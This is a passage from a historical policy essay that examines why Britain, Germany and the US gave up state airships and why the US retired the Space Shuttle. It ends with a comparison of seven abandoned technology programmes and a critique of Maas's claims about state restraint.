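NASA soon returned to nuclear propulsion. In March 2026 it announced Space Reactor-1 Freedom, a spacecraft with nuclear electric propulsion that it hopes to send to Mars by the end of 2028.

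## State airships after R101 and the Hindenburg

Danger had little to do with the end of nuclear bombers and rockets. It seems a better explanation for the end of the great airships, but the timing leaves some doubt. Britain, Germany and the United States all built them between the world wars and gave them up after crashes that made headlines around the world. But seven months after its worst crash, the British government still planned to keep an airship flying. The US Navy lost three before it stopped building them, and Germany finished a new one after the Hindenburg burned.

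### Range and lift

A rigid airship has a metal frame under a fabric cover, with separate gasbags inside. In the 1920s it could cross an ocean, which very few aeroplanes could. Davison (2015), in *The R.101 story*, gives aeroplanes of the time a range of 300 to 500 miles. By 1927, when Charles Lindbergh flew from New York to Paris, more than a hundred people had crossed the Atlantic by airship.

Britain wanted airships to carry mail, officials and a few passengers to India, Canada and Australia in days instead of weeks. The US Navy wanted them as scouts that could search more of the Pacific than a cruiser could. Flying an airship longer than two football pitches over a foreign capital was also good for national prestige.

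An airship rises because its gas weighs less than the air it displaces. At freezing point, a cubic metre of hydrogen can lift about 1.20 kilograms and a cubic metre of helium about 1.11, or 7% less. Hydrogen is cheap and any industrial country can make it, but it burns fiercely if it mixes with air and ignites. Helium does not burn, but in the 1920s and 1930s nearly all of it came from American natural gas, and a 1925 law let the US government restrict exports.

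### R100 and R101

Britain had already abandoned airships once. In 1921, R38, a naval airship that Britain was selling to the United States, broke up over the Humber and killed 44 people. The government closed its programme and the staff dispersed. Within a few years MPs of all parties wanted airships again.

Samuel Hoare, the Conservative air minister, agreed in principle in 1923 to subsidise a private company, because he thought the venture too uncertain for a government department. The Labour government that took office in 1924 chose a competition instead. Under its Imperial Airship Scheme, the Air Ministry would build R101 at its works at Cardington, near Bedford, and a subsidiary of the arms company Vickers would build R100 for a fixed price. Hoare later told the dominions' prime ministers that with two ships, "a purely accidental failure of one ship should not terminate the whole programme".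 Sir John Simon, who led the inquiry into the R101 crash, quoted this to MPs in 1931, in a debate printed in Hansard as *Statement by the Prime Minister*.

R101 was originally due to fly to India in January 1927, but neither ship flew until late 1929. By then R101 was far too heavy, partly because of new safety rules and partly because of its diesel engines. The ministry had chosen diesel because petrol vapour seemed too dangerous in the tropics. The figures below, in tons, come from Simon's speech and from *Cause of the Loss of R.101* (1931), a summary of the inquiry's findings.

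| | Planned | As built, 1929 | After rebuilding, 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total lift | 150 | 149 | 167 |
| Weight of the ship | 90 | 114 | 118 |
| Useful lift | 60 | 35 | 49 |

The useful lift had to cover the crew, water, stores, passengers and fuel, and the fuel for the first leg to Egypt alone weighed 25 tons. Helium would have reduced the total lift by 7%, or 11 tons for the ship in its 1929 form. That would have left 24 tons of useful lift, less than the weight of the fuel for that leg.

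To gain lift, engineers removed fittings and loosened the wires around the gasbags so that the bags could expand. They then cut the ship in half and inserted another section, which made it 777 feet long. The looser bags rubbed against bolts and girders at thousands of points. Frank McWade, the resident inspector, wrote in July 1930 that he could not recommend extending the permit to fly until somebody dealt with this, but his superiors decided that padding the metal would be enough. Davison also quotes a warning, sent in June to the designer and the director at Cardington, that the outer covers of both ships had no margin of safety for flight in rough air, and that the risk of a long flight might be greater than was "justified by the need to fulfil public expectation". Nobody passed the warning on to the ministry.

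### The flight to India

Lord Thomson, the air minister, had publicly promised not to pressure the technical staff. But he wanted to fly to India and return in time to report to the Imperial Conference, which opened in London on 1 October 1930. R100 had flown to Montreal and back that summer, so only R101 remained unproven. The rebuilt R101 made its only trial flight on the day the conference opened. The crew had planned to fly for 24 hours but flew for 16, and a faulty oil cooler prevented the full-speed test.

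It is uncertain how far Thomson forced the decision. According to a report in Papers Past, one witness told the inquiry that he had decided on his own initiative that the ship must go, but had not been insistent. The Evening Post's *Inquiry Ends* (1930) reports evidence that nobody could ask the Treasury for more money until the ships had done some flying. Hoare said that as minister he had faced constant demands from MPs for quick results. A minister could make the programme's needs fairly clear to his staff without giving a direct order.

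R101 left Cardington on the evening of 4 October with 54 people on board. Forecasters had predicted winds of 20 to 30 knots over northern France, but the ship met winds of 40 to 50. Shortly after two in the morning, near Beauvais, it dived, levelled out briefly and dived again. It hit the ground slowly, with an impact that one survivor described as a "crunch" in The National Archives' *Extract from the Report of the R.101 Inquiry* (1931). Then the hydrogen caught fire. Forty-eight people died, including Thomson and most of the country's airship designers. Davison thinks they would probably have survived the crash without the fire.

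Simon's court of inquiry reported in March 1931. According to Papers Past's *The Airship Disaster*, it ruled out structural break-up, control failure and crew incompetence. It thought the most likely cause was a tear in the front of the cover, which exposed a gasbag to the wind and let gas escape suddenly. Lawton (2018), in *Control, Response and Crash of HMA R.101*, agrees about the loss of gas but argues that the ship was recovering from its first dive when an elevator cable broke.

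The court also concluded that R101 would not have left that evening if public policy had not made leaving seem highly desirable. In his private notes, J. T. C. Moore-Brabazon, one of Simon's two assessors, blamed the "subordination of technical problems to political pressure" and complained that nobody at the Air Ministry had been strong enough to veto a project that was politically desirable but not technically ready. This is close to the fifth step of the pessimistic argument, in which people with reasons to continue discount the warnings.

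### The decisions of 1931

On 14 May 1931 the Prime Minister, Ramsay MacDonald, gave the House of Commons three choices. Britain could resume building large airships, which he expected nobody to support. It could scrap everything except a small records office, at £20,000 a year. Or it could repair R100 and use it for research, with no new ships and no spectacular flights, at £120,000 to £140,000 a year. A committee looking for savings preferred to scrap the programme. The government chose research, and The Spectator (1931) noted that Hoare and Simon both approved.

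Their reasons closely follow the pessimistic argument. The programme had cost £2.35 million, and Hoare said that after spending so much, it would be a false economy to scrap the experiment to save £100,000 a year. He also said Britain should not let Germany and America go on alone. MacDonald mentioned the 380 people still working at Cardington, down from 860.

By August the cabinet had rejected these arguments and decided to end airship development. The Committee on National Expenditure had forecast a budget deficit of £120 million, and foreign investors were selling the pound. According to *HM Airship R100* (2012), the decision to sell R100 for scrap followed in November. Workers broke up the ship, which had crossed the Atlantic twice, and the metal sold for a few hundred pounds.

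Comparing May with August makes it possible to separate the effect of the deaths from that of the budget. In May the government, Hoare and Simon all knew about the deaths and the inquiry's findings, and they still wanted to keep R100. The committee that preferred to scrap it cited cost. The new information in August was financial. So although the crash ended the building of large airships, the budget crisis ended the rest of the programme. The saving was less than a thousandth of the forecast deficit, which suggests that the programme had hardly any supporters by then.

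But the crash had also made the programme easy to cut. It had killed the minister who championed airships and, in MacDonald's words, "practically all" the men with the skill to build them. The remaining ship's cover was rotting. Peter Masefield, a historian of R101, wrote that a finance official had told him money for a larger successor, R102, was about to be approved when R101 crashed. This account is second-hand and dates from decades later, but if it is right, without the crash the programme would have entered the crisis with more supporters but also a much larger bill.

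### Germany and American helium

Germany had the best record with passenger airships. The Graf Zeppelin, which first flew in 1928, went round the world and then carried passengers to Brazil for years without killing any of them. In 1935 the Nazi government moved passenger flights into a new company under state control. The next year the government sent the Graf Zeppelin and the new Hindenburg around the country on a propaganda tour.

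The Hindenburg's designers had hoped to use helium but could not get it. On 6 May 1937 the airship caught fire while landing at Lakehurst, New Jersey, and burned in about half a minute. A spark of static electricity most likely ignited leaking hydrogen, though nobody has proved it. The fire killed 35 of the 97 people on board and one man on the ground. Fewer people died than in the R101 crash, but newsreel cameras filmed the Hindenburg fire.

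Germany immediately stopped carrying passengers in hydrogen airships, but it did not give up airships. The Zeppelin company finished a sister ship to the Hindenburg, and the US Congress changed the law in 1937 so that foreign airlines could buy helium. But after Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, Harold Ickes, the American Interior Secretary, refused to approve the sale because he thought helium might have military uses. The new ship flew with hydrogen instead. It made 30 flights without a paying passenger and stopped flying when war began. In 1940 Hermann Göring, the air minister, had it and the old Graf Zeppelin broken up for their metal.

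The Hindenburg fire clearly ended passenger airship flights in 1937, and the risk fell almost entirely on people who had chosen to travel. The German government intended to replace hydrogen with helium, but could not get it because the United States controlled the supply.

### The US Navy

The US Navy had all the helium it wanted, but its airships still crashed. Shenandoah broke up in a thunderstorm over Ohio in 1925, killing 14. Akron went down in a storm off New Jersey in April 1933. It carried almost no life-saving equipment, and 73 people died, most of them in the cold water. The dead included Rear Admiral William Moffett, who had done more than anyone to win support for naval airships.

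Congress investigated, and the Navy went on flying Akron's new sister ship, Macon. It could carry five small aeroplanes and launch and recover them in flight, which greatly extended the area it could search. A storm damaged its frame in 1934, and the Navy put off some of the repairs. In February 1935 a gust tore off the upper fin near Big Sur, California, and the ship sank. This time the crew had life jackets and rafts, and only two men died.

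The Navy built no more rigid airships, although a committee of engineers under William Durand advised it to continue. The deaths alone can't explain this, since Macon's loss killed far fewer people than Akron's. By 1935 the Navy had lost three of the four large airships it had operated, and many officers doubted that the type was worth replacing. In exercises, opposing fighters repeatedly "shot down" Macon. Long-range flying boats were also becoming available, and the Navy could buy many for the price of one airship.

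### Flying boats and airliners

In 1930 no aeroplane in regular service could do what the British had planned for R101. Imperial Airways, the subsidised British airline, had flown to Karachi since 1929, but the journey took a week, with many stops and a train ride across part of Europe. Its flying boats had a range of roughly 650 miles. Aeroplane travel was also dangerous. Nearly 30 passengers died on American airlines for every 100 million passenger-miles.

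By 1939 the American rate had fallen to just over one. That summer Pan American began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in the Boeing 314, a flying boat with a range of about 3,500 miles. It cruised at about 180 miles an hour, more than twice the Hindenburg's speed, and crossed in about a day instead of two or three. It needed a crew of about 11, compared with about 40 for the Hindenburg. The safety comparison is less one-sided over oceans, because Pan American had lost two flying boats in the Pacific in 1938 with everyone on board.

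Germany had a substitute in sight when it scrapped its last airships, and the US Navy had one by the mid-1930s. Britain had only a partial one in 1931. It gave up hope of fast, direct flights to India and made do with steamships and flights in short hops, a real loss to anyone who believed R101's successors would work.

### Would airships have survived without the accidents?

Britain would probably not have continued its airship programme for long even if R101 had not crashed. In January 1929, before either R100 or R101 had flown, Sir John Higgins, the senior officer responsible for research, wrote that the ministry should "cut our losses at the earliest possible stage" if the flights were discouraging. The flights were discouraging, as both ships fell well short of the planned lift, and the proposed solution was to build bigger ones.

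Simon explained to MPs that designers always wanted a bigger airship because doubling every dimension multiplies the surface by four but the volume, and so the lift, by eight. He also pointed out that wind could almost stop an airship. At its cruising speed of 63 knots, R101 would have advanced at only 13 knots against a 50-knot headwind. Some experts had told him that a practical airship would need to fly at 100 to 120 miles an hour. Aeroplanes reached such speeds easily, and they improved quickly because manufacturers could build dozens, learn from the failures and sell the next model. An airship programme had only one or two ships, so a single crash could destroy half the fleet.

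If R101 had not crashed, Britain might have built R102, or might have postponed it in August 1931. German passengers could have kept crossing the Atlantic by airship until September 1939 if the Hindenburg had not burned. After the war, landplanes using long concrete runways would have taken the traffic. On this view, airships would have been abandoned anyway, and the accidents only made it happen a few years sooner, perhaps more in Britain. The Space Shuttle's two fatal accidents later raised the same question of whether accidents end a programme or only hasten its end.

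Imagining airships without accidents is a little artificial, though, because the crashes resulted partly from the same weakness that made airships uncompetitive. Airships had to be enormous and very light, so they were bound to be fragile in storms, and strengthening them used up lift that was supposed to carry paying loads.

### Blimps and later airships

The US Navy kept its blimps, which have no rigid frame and hold their shape by gas pressure. They were cheap, used helium and could stay over a convoy for many hours looking for submarines. The Navy flew well over a hundred of them in the Second World War and retired the last in 1962.

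Governments have occasionally returned to airships. The US Army ordered a large surveillance airship in 2010, flew it once in 2012 and cancelled the project in 2013. Its British designers bought the airship back for $301,000 and flew it as the Airlander 10 from 2016, until it broke free of its mast in 2017 and collapsed.

The most successful modern airship, the Zeppelin NT, is a helium craft with a light internal frame, and is smaller than R101 or the Hindenburg. It has carried sightseers over southern Germany since 2001, and had taken more than 55,000 passengers by 2009. In California, a company backed by Google co-founder Sergey Brin has test-flown Pathfinder 1, a rigid airship about 400 feet long, roughly half the length of R101. Nobody has restored the long-distance passenger service that Germany ended in 1937.

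## The Space Shuttle after Challenger and Columbia

Fourteen people died in two Space Shuttle accidents, and the American government responded to each differently. It built a replacement for Challenger, which broke up in 1986, and continued the program. After Columbia broke up in 2003, the government decided within a year to retire the Shuttle, but kept flying it until 2011.

Retiring the Shuttle was a sacrifice, because it still worked and the United States could not launch its own astronauts for almost nine years afterwards. But NASA kept many of the Shuttle's parts, and its newest rocket uses the Shuttle's engines and boosters.

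### What NASA promised in 1972

The Shuttle consisted of a winged orbiter the size of a small airliner, an external fuel tank and two solid-fuel boosters. The orbiter carried the crew and cargo and glided back to a runway. The boosters parachuted into the sea for reuse, so NASA threw away only the tank.

NASA had wanted the Shuttle to supply a series of space stations, but Nixon rejected the stations in the same cutbacks that left the NERVA nuclear rocket without a mission. NASA then justified the Shuttle on economic grounds, arguing that if one reusable vehicle launched every American satellite, civilian and military, it would fly about 50 times a year and each flight would be cheap. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that NASA offered to develop the Shuttle for $5.15 billion and fly it for $7.7 million per mission. In *Planned Development of the Space Shuttle Vehicle* (1972),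 NASA publicly put the cost at less than $10 million per flight and promised to cut the cost of putting a pound into orbit from at least $600 to $100.

White House budget officials knew that these studies were too optimistic, but Nixon cared more about jobs in important states in an election year. *The Space Shuttle Decision* reports that aerospace employment had fallen from more than 1.4 million in 1967 to 900,000 in mid-1971. James Fletcher, the head of NASA, also told the White House that it was "unthinkable" for other countries to have people in space while the United States did not. The Shuttle therefore began much as the pessimistic argument would predict, with jobs and rivalry outweighing doubts about its value.

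The promises also made the Shuttle more dangerous. To win the military's business, NASA gave the orbiter a huge cargo bay and wings large enough to let it steer 1,100 miles to one side during its descent. To save on development costs, it chose solid-fuel boosters, which no piloted spacecraft had used before. It also left out a crew escape system because it expected the Shuttle to be far safer than earlier spacecraft.

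### What the flights cost

| | Promised | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Flights a year | About 50 | 4.5 on average, 9 in the best year |
| Cost per flight, in 2010 dollars | About $33 million | About $1.2 billion, excluding development |
| Time to prepare an orbiter for its next flight | 10 working days | 67 days on average by the end of 1985 |

The two costs measure different things. *Space Shuttle Costs* (Pielke, 2011) gets the higher figure by dividing all spending from 1982 to 2010 by the number of flights. Including development raises the average to $1.5 billion per flight and the total to more than $192 billion. The promise seems to have covered only the marginal cost, the extra cost of one more flight when the staff and launch sites are already paid for. Roger Pielke, a policy analyst, told Michigan Public (2011) that NASA had promised 48 flights a year at a marginal cost of about $15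 million each.

The investigation board put the cost of a mission in 1985 at more than $140 million, seven times the original promise after adjusting for inflation. That figure leaves out much of the Shuttle's spending. Pielke's table lists a total of $3.1 billion for that year, or almost $350 million for each of the nine flights.

Most of the money went on keeping the programme ready to fly. In 2004, when no Shuttle flew, the programme cost $5.0 billion in 2010 dollars, compared with $3.8 billion in 2009, when there were five flights. The low flight rate explains only part of the gap between the promised and actual cost per flight. Even if the 2009 budget had paid for 50 flights, each would have cost $77 million, more than twice the promised amount.

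The Shuttle's development cost only 15% more than projected, but the vehicle could not do what NASA had promised.

### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 hot gas burned through a joint in one of Challenger's boosters, and the Shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch. The evening before, engineers had argued with managers about whether the weather was too cold to launch safely. NASA's most senior managers did not know about the argument.

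President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, who had been Secretary of State when Nixon gave up biological weapons. The commission found that NASA had gradually accepted more risk and that its safety staff had been largely silent. NASA had declared the Shuttle "operational" after only four flights, which put it under enormous pressure to keep to a schedule. As with R101, officials under pressure to continue had discounted the warnings.

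The Rogers Commission recommended a new booster joint and an independent safety office. NASA resumed Shuttle flights 32 months after the Challenger accident and built a new orbiter, Endeavour. By Pielke's figures, the government spent $9.4 billion (in 2010 dollars) on the Shuttle in 1987, more than in any other year, although the Shuttle did not fly that year.

But the government did give up the idea that the Shuttle should launch everything. In August 1986 Reagan announced that it would no longer carry commercial satellites, although it had 44 orders waiting. NASA lost little money by this, since it had been charging customers $42 million for launches that cost more than three times as much. The Defense Department moved nearly all its future payloads to ordinary rockets. This was fairly easy because the Air Force had ordered some large Titan rockets in 1985 to avoid depending on the Shuttle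 alone.

When President Carter reviewed the late and over-budget Shuttle programme in 1979, one of the main reasons for continuing it was that the Shuttle would launch the satellites needed to verify an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union. By 2003 the Shuttle no longer carried national security payloads, so the Pentagon had little reason to defend it.

### Columbia and the 2004 policy

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam from the external tank hit its left wing. Some engineers tried to get pictures of the damage while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the hole the foam had made, and Columbia broke up over Texas 16 minutes before it was due to land.

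The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. Foam had struck the shuttle on earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to treat it as acceptable, much as they had treated the damaged booster seals before Challenger. The reforms of 1986 had evidently not lasted. The board therefore had no confidence that NASA could fly the shuttle safely for more than a few years on "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone.

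The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *A Look Ahead* (2003) calls the Shuttle "not inherently unsafe" and supports a return to flight, but says the country should replace it as soon as possible as its main way of carrying people to orbit. To fly the Shuttle beyond 2010, NASA would first have to recertify it, which meant checking every material, component and system. According to Warwick, Harold Gehman, the board's chairman, said "it may not pass, or it may be too expensive".

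On 14 January 2004 President George W. Bush announced that the Shuttle would finish building the International Space Station and then retire, in about 2010. NASA would develop a new spacecraft and return to the Moon by 2020. Most of the money was to come from NASA's existing budget, so the new programme depended on retiring the Shuttle.

This makes it hard to say how much danger influenced the decision to retire the Shuttle. The Shuttle had already been expensive for two decades when the accident happened in 2003, and NASA had expected to fly it until about 2020 or later. Scientific American's *Truckin' Up to Low Earth Orbit, Part 2* attributes the 2010 retirement date partly to declining confidence in the Shuttle's reliability. The accident therefore probably brought the end forward by about ten years, as crashes had hastened the end of airships.

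The Challenger accident had not led the government to abandon the Shuttle, although it killed as many people as the Columbia accident. In 1986 the Shuttle had been flying for only five years, and NASA could blame the accident on a fault in one joint. By 2003 the orbiters were ageing, a second crew had died after similar management failures, and the Shuttle had lost most of its work apart from the space station. The government had also tried and failed to develop successors, including the X-33 in the 1990s, mainly because they depended on technology that did not yet exist. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board advised the government to set less ambitious requirements and build a vehicle whose first purpose was to carry people safely.

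### How dangerous the Shuttle was

Before the Challenger accident, NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected a single loss.

The managers had little basis for their number. According to *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, NASA produced disturbingly high risk estimates early in the Apollo programme but then stopped making them to avoid alarming the public. It later designed the Shuttle without that kind of analysis.

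NASA later built a model that combined the chances of hundreds of possible failures. The *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, put the average risk at 1 in 85 per flight, with a likely range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. The previous version of the model had given 1 in 67. NASA had lost two Shuttles in 129 flights, or about 1 in 65, so the model agreed fairly well with experience.

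In 2011 NASA applied the model to the early flights. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes the results from the newspaper Florida Today. The risk was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, and 1 in 90 by 2011. Orr (2015) cites the same study for a risk of 1 in 12 on the first flight, which had ejection seats.

By these figures, NASA should have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in the first 25 flights, but it lost one. The estimates may be too high, or NASA may have been lucky. Even if the estimates were right, there was about a one in four chance of losing no more than one Shuttle.

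Repeated flights made people more confident in the Shuttle, but *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The risk fell sharply only after the Challenger and Columbia accidents had revealed those causes.

By 2009 the risk to the Shuttle from launch debris such as foam had fallen by about 70%. The largest remaining danger was a collision with tiny meteoroids or debris in orbit, and much of the other risk came from the Shuttle's basic design. NASA could not have made it as safe as an airliner without building a different vehicle.

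The crews bore nearly all of this risk. A study for the investigation board estimated that Columbia's falling debris had a 9% to 24% chance of seriously injuring at least one person on the ground, although it hurt nobody. If the orbiter had broken up over a city such as Houston, one or two casualties would have been likely.

### Eight more years

The Shuttle's retirement took so long mainly because of the Space Station. The station was only partly built in 2003, and its remaining large sections, including European and Japanese laboratories, needed the Shuttle's cargo bay. Retiring the Shuttle at once would have broken the United States' commitments to its partners and left much of their hardware on the ground.

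NASA did not fly the Shuttle again until July 2005. A large piece of foam came off the tank on that flight too, though it missed the orbiter, and the next launch was a year later. The Shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia. At a risk of 1 in 85 per flight, the chance of losing another crew was about 23%. Officials did not have this estimate in 2004, but they knew that NASA had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights. The government considered the Shuttle too dangerous to keep indefinitely but accepted a considerable risk to finish the station.

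NASA also took a risk to repair the Hubble Space Telescope. Sean O'Keefe, the agency's head, had cancelled the last repair mission because the crew could not shelter in the space station if their orbiter was damaged. His successor, Michael Griffin, restored the mission after public protests, and it flew in 2009 with Endeavour waiting on another launch pad in case the crew needed rescuing.

As 2010 approached, some members of Congress wanted to keep the Shuttle longer, partly because Russia's 2008 war with Georgia made them uneasy about depending on Russian spacecraft. A study published by SpacePolicyOnline found that an extension would require several billion dollars in additional funding. Without that money, it would delay the Shuttle's replacement and only postpone the gap in the country's ability to launch astronauts. NASA's independent safety panel opposed an extension because of the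 added risk to crews.

Delays and one extra mission pushed the last launch to 8 July 2011. Neither Bush nor his successor, Barack Obama, reversed the decision to retire the Shuttle, even though its replacement was running late. By then, to keep flying the Shuttle, NASA would have had to recertify old orbiters and reopen supply contracts it had begun to close.

### Soyuz seats and commercial crew

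In 2004, Soyuz, a Russian capsule that carries three people, could only partly replace the Shuttle. It kept the International Space Station occupied while the Shuttle was grounded, but it could not carry a laboratory into orbit. Once the station was complete, Soyuz could handle most crew transport, and Russian, European and Japanese cargo ships could bring supplies.

Before NASA could pay for seats on Russia's Soyuz, Congress had to relax a law that restricted payments to Russia's space agency because of Russian dealings with Iran. NASA bought about 70 seats for $3.9 billion, an average of about $55 million each, and the price had reached about $90 million by 2020. The US government had once called it unthinkable to be left out of human spaceflight, but it accepted years of dependence on the country it had raced to the Moon. This is fairly strong evidence against the fourth step of the pessimistic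 argument.

The dependence lasted longer than the four or five years officials expected when Bush set the Shuttle's retirement date. In 2014 NASA chose two companies, SpaceX and Boeing, to develop capsules and sell it flights. SpaceX's Crew Dragon first carried astronauts in May 2020, almost nine years after the last Shuttle landed. Boeing's Starliner carried two people to the station in June 2024, but its thrusters malfunctioned, and NASA brought the astronauts home on a Crew Dragon in March 2025.

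### The Shuttle's parts in a new rocket

NASA's own replacement was the Constellation programme, with a crew capsule, Orion, and two rockets that reused Shuttle technology. The smaller rocket had a first stage derived from the Shuttle's solid boosters. In 2009 an independent committee found that the plans did not fit the budget, and in February 2010 President Obama proposed to cancel the programme. NASA had by then spent about $9 billion on it.

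Congress accepted only part of this. A law passed that October kept Orion and ordered NASA to build a large new rocket, the Space Launch System, using the contracts, workers and hardware of the Shuttle and Constellation as far as practicable. In July 2011 a writer quoted by Althouse (2011) warned that pressure from Congress and industry to move quickly on such a rocket risked repeating the Shuttle's mistake, because NASA did not yet have a clear idea of how it would use the rocket.

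The Space Launch System has four Shuttle main engines, longer versions of the Shuttle's boosters and a central stage that resembles its fuel tank. All four engines on the first flight had already flown on Shuttles. NASA designed them for reuse but now lets them fall into the ocean after each launch. In 2022 NASA's inspector general estimated that each of the first four flights would cost $4.1 billion, including Orion and ground operations. That is far more than a Shuttle flight cost, though the rocket, unlike the Shuttle, can send people to the Moon.

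The Space Launch System was supposed to be ready by the end of 2016 but first flew, without a crew, in November 2022. In 2025 the White House proposed ending it after its third flight, and Congress responded by voting $4.1 billion for a fourth and fifth rocket. In April 2026 it carried four astronauts around the Moon. NASA plans to use it next in 2027, to practise docking with lunar landers in Earth orbit, and hopes to land people on the Moon in 2028.

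The survival of the engines, boosters and contractors fits the second step of the pessimistic argument, and it makes the Shuttle's retirement look partly like a programme returning under a new name. But the government changed the arrangement that had made the Shuttle so dangerous for its crews. Astronauts in Orion sit on top of the rocket, where falling foam cannot hit them, and an escape system can pull the capsule away during launch.

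Other parts of the idea survive elsewhere. The US Space Force flies the X-37B, a small uncrewed spaceplane that began as a NASA project. SpaceX lands and reuses the first stage of its Falcon 9 rocket. The Falcon 9 flew more than 150 times in 2025, three times the rate NASA had promised for the Shuttle.

The United States abandoned the Shuttle and the plan to carry people and heavy cargo together in one large winged spacecraft, but not human spaceflight or reusable rockets. The Shuttle's retirement is good evidence that danger can contribute to a government's decision to retire a machine it still uses, even if it must then depend on a rival, but much weaker evidence that a government will give up the purpose it built the machine for.

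## Whether hazard, cost or lack of use ended the programmes

Governments gave danger, cost and lack of use as reasons for these seven decisions, often in combination. The table compares the cases on the six questions. Its nuclear power case is Germany, which closed more working reactors than any of the other five countries that decided to stop.

| Case | Military value | Substitute | Stage and earnings | Who could stop it | Hazard | Rivals and duration |
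|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons, 1969 | Low, though the Joint Chiefs wanted them | Nuclear weapons | Working arsenal, no earnings | The President | Disease among bystanders, seen only in animal trials | Soviet programme grew; decision lasted |
| US supersonic airliner, 1971 | Almost none | Subsonic jets | No finished prototype | Congress | Noise (tested) and ozone loss (predicted) for bystanders | Concorde and Tu-144 went on; decision lasted |
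| German nuclear power, 2000–2023 | None | Coal, gas, wind and solar | Working and profitable | Parliament | Accident harming bystanders, seen abroad | France went on; decision lasted |
| Fast breeders, 1983–2016 | Little, except at times in France | Conventional reactors | Demonstration plants that lost money | Congress, cabinets, one German state | Accidents and spread of plutonium; fires and leaks seen | Russia, India and China went on; some research survived |
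| Nuclear bomber, missile and rocket, 1961–1973 | Low by the end | Ballistic missiles, chemical rockets | Ground tests, no earnings | The President and Congress | Crash harming bystanders, never seen | Soviet bomber also failed; rocket research returned |
| State airships, 1931–1940 | Some for the US Navy | Partial in 1931, aeroplanes later | Flying, few earnings | Ministers and the US Navy | Crashes killing mainly crews and passengers | Others went on for a few years; decision lasted |
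| Space Shuttle, 2004–2011 | Almost none by 2003 | Soyuz, in part | In service, very expensive | The President and Congress | Two accidents that killed crews | Russia went on; parts survive in a new rocket |

No sponsor in the table still badly needed the technology for its defence, and most had an alternative that met much of the same need. Hazard may therefore have influenced these decisions less than the accidents and protests suggest.

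### If the technology had been safe, or useful

The hazard was necessary for the decision to abandon a technology if the sponsor would have continued with a safe version that was otherwise the same. It was sufficient if the sponsor would have stopped even if the dangerous technology had been cheap and useful.

Nobody can check whether a programme would have continued if it had been safer, cheaper or more widely used. But sponsors often kept one risky technology while giving up another, and those choices are some guide to what they would tolerate.

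German nuclear power is the only one of the seven cases in which the hazard was probably both necessary and enough to end the programme. Merkel had extended the reactors' lives a few months before Fukushima, so she is unlikely to have closed them if she had still thought them safe. Parliament closed the plants even though they made money and people used their electricity. Germany kept burning coal, which kills far more people in normal operation than nuclear power does. The government was acting on fear of a rare and terrible accident, rather than trying to reduce deaths from electricity in general.

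Germany also gave up less by phasing out nuclear power than a country with a growing nuclear industry would have. According to AI Impacts' case study of nuclear power, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), nobody had started building a reactor in Germany since 1982, so the country lost the remaining years of its old plants but hardly any new orders.

Austria's Zwentendorf plant closely resembles the German case. It was finished and would surely have opened if voters had thought it safe, but the vote was so close that other motives may have decided it.

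In two other cases, hazard and poor value seem to have been needed together. A safe biological weapon is hard to imagine, but if nobody had objected to germ warfare, Laird would have had little reason to ask for a review, and a small, cheap programme that few people needed might have continued for years. If the weapons had been useful, though, Nixon would probably have kept them. He kept chemical weapons, which the public also hated, because the Pentagon thought it needed them.

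Without the sonic boom, the American supersonic airliner could have flown from coast to coast at supersonic speed and would have had a much better chance of making money. The votes of March 1971 were so close that a safe version would probably have survived that year. A profitable but noisy version that flew supersonically only over the sea might also have survived, since Congress kept funding the plane for years after the complaints from Oklahoma City.

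Most of the breeders would have ended even if they had been safe, because uranium stayed cheap. Carter tried to stop Clinch River over the danger of spreading plutonium but failed, and Congress stopped it later, after its cost had risen. In France, the Greens opposed both Superphénix and the conventional reactors, but Jospin's coalition with them closed Superphénix, which lost money, and kept the conventional reactors, which supplied most of the country's electricity. Safety did stop Kalkar, because a German state refused the permits on those grounds. If Kalkar had been safe, it would have opened and then probably lost money like the others.

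The nuclear bomber, the nuclear cruise missile and the NERVA rocket had lost their purpose, and making them perfectly safe would not have restored it. Kennedy asked for more nuclear missiles in the same message that ended the bomber, so he was not trying to avoid dangerous technology. NERVA had no spacecraft to propel once Nixon had declined to go to Mars.

Accidents hastened the end of the airships and the Shuttle. Even a safe airship would soon have lost its passengers to aeroplanes. Governments kept supporting aeroplanes, although they also crashed often in 1930. The US government kept the Shuttle after Challenger and retired it only after Columbia, when the Shuttle had little work left outside the space station. NASA would probably have flown a safe Shuttle for about ten more years.

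### Did Maas find restraint or just bad investments?

In an essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas takes a more hopeful view. He accepts that some sponsors stopped because a technology seemed unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and others because of political instability or quarrels between institutions. But he thinks that in "a few cases" they were responding to real concerns about risk, treaties, international standing or public pressure. He concludes that states have shown more restraint than one would expect if they simply followed their interests.

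His warning about hindsight holds up well in these cases. The American biological weapons worked in trials, and NERVA's engineers had met most of their goals in ground tests, so technical impossibility does not explain why the government gave them up. The difficulty with NERVA was that the engine was not worth having even if it worked.

Some of Maas's examples are less convincing. He says that nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because of "risk concerns and costs", and he lists nuclear ramjet missiles among the weapons that the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments. Cost and the arrival of ballistic missiles did more to end both. Maas also attributes the decline of the early electric car to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, but the poor batteries of the time probably explain more of it.

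Maas has put his list at about 160 candidates, but only part of it is evidence about governments that abandoned their own programmes. He says many of the candidates need much more investigation. The list also includes inventions that came late and weapons that nobody built, such as a 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed. A government that never builds a proposed weapon has no factory to close and few workers to lay off.

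### The value that a sponsor gave up

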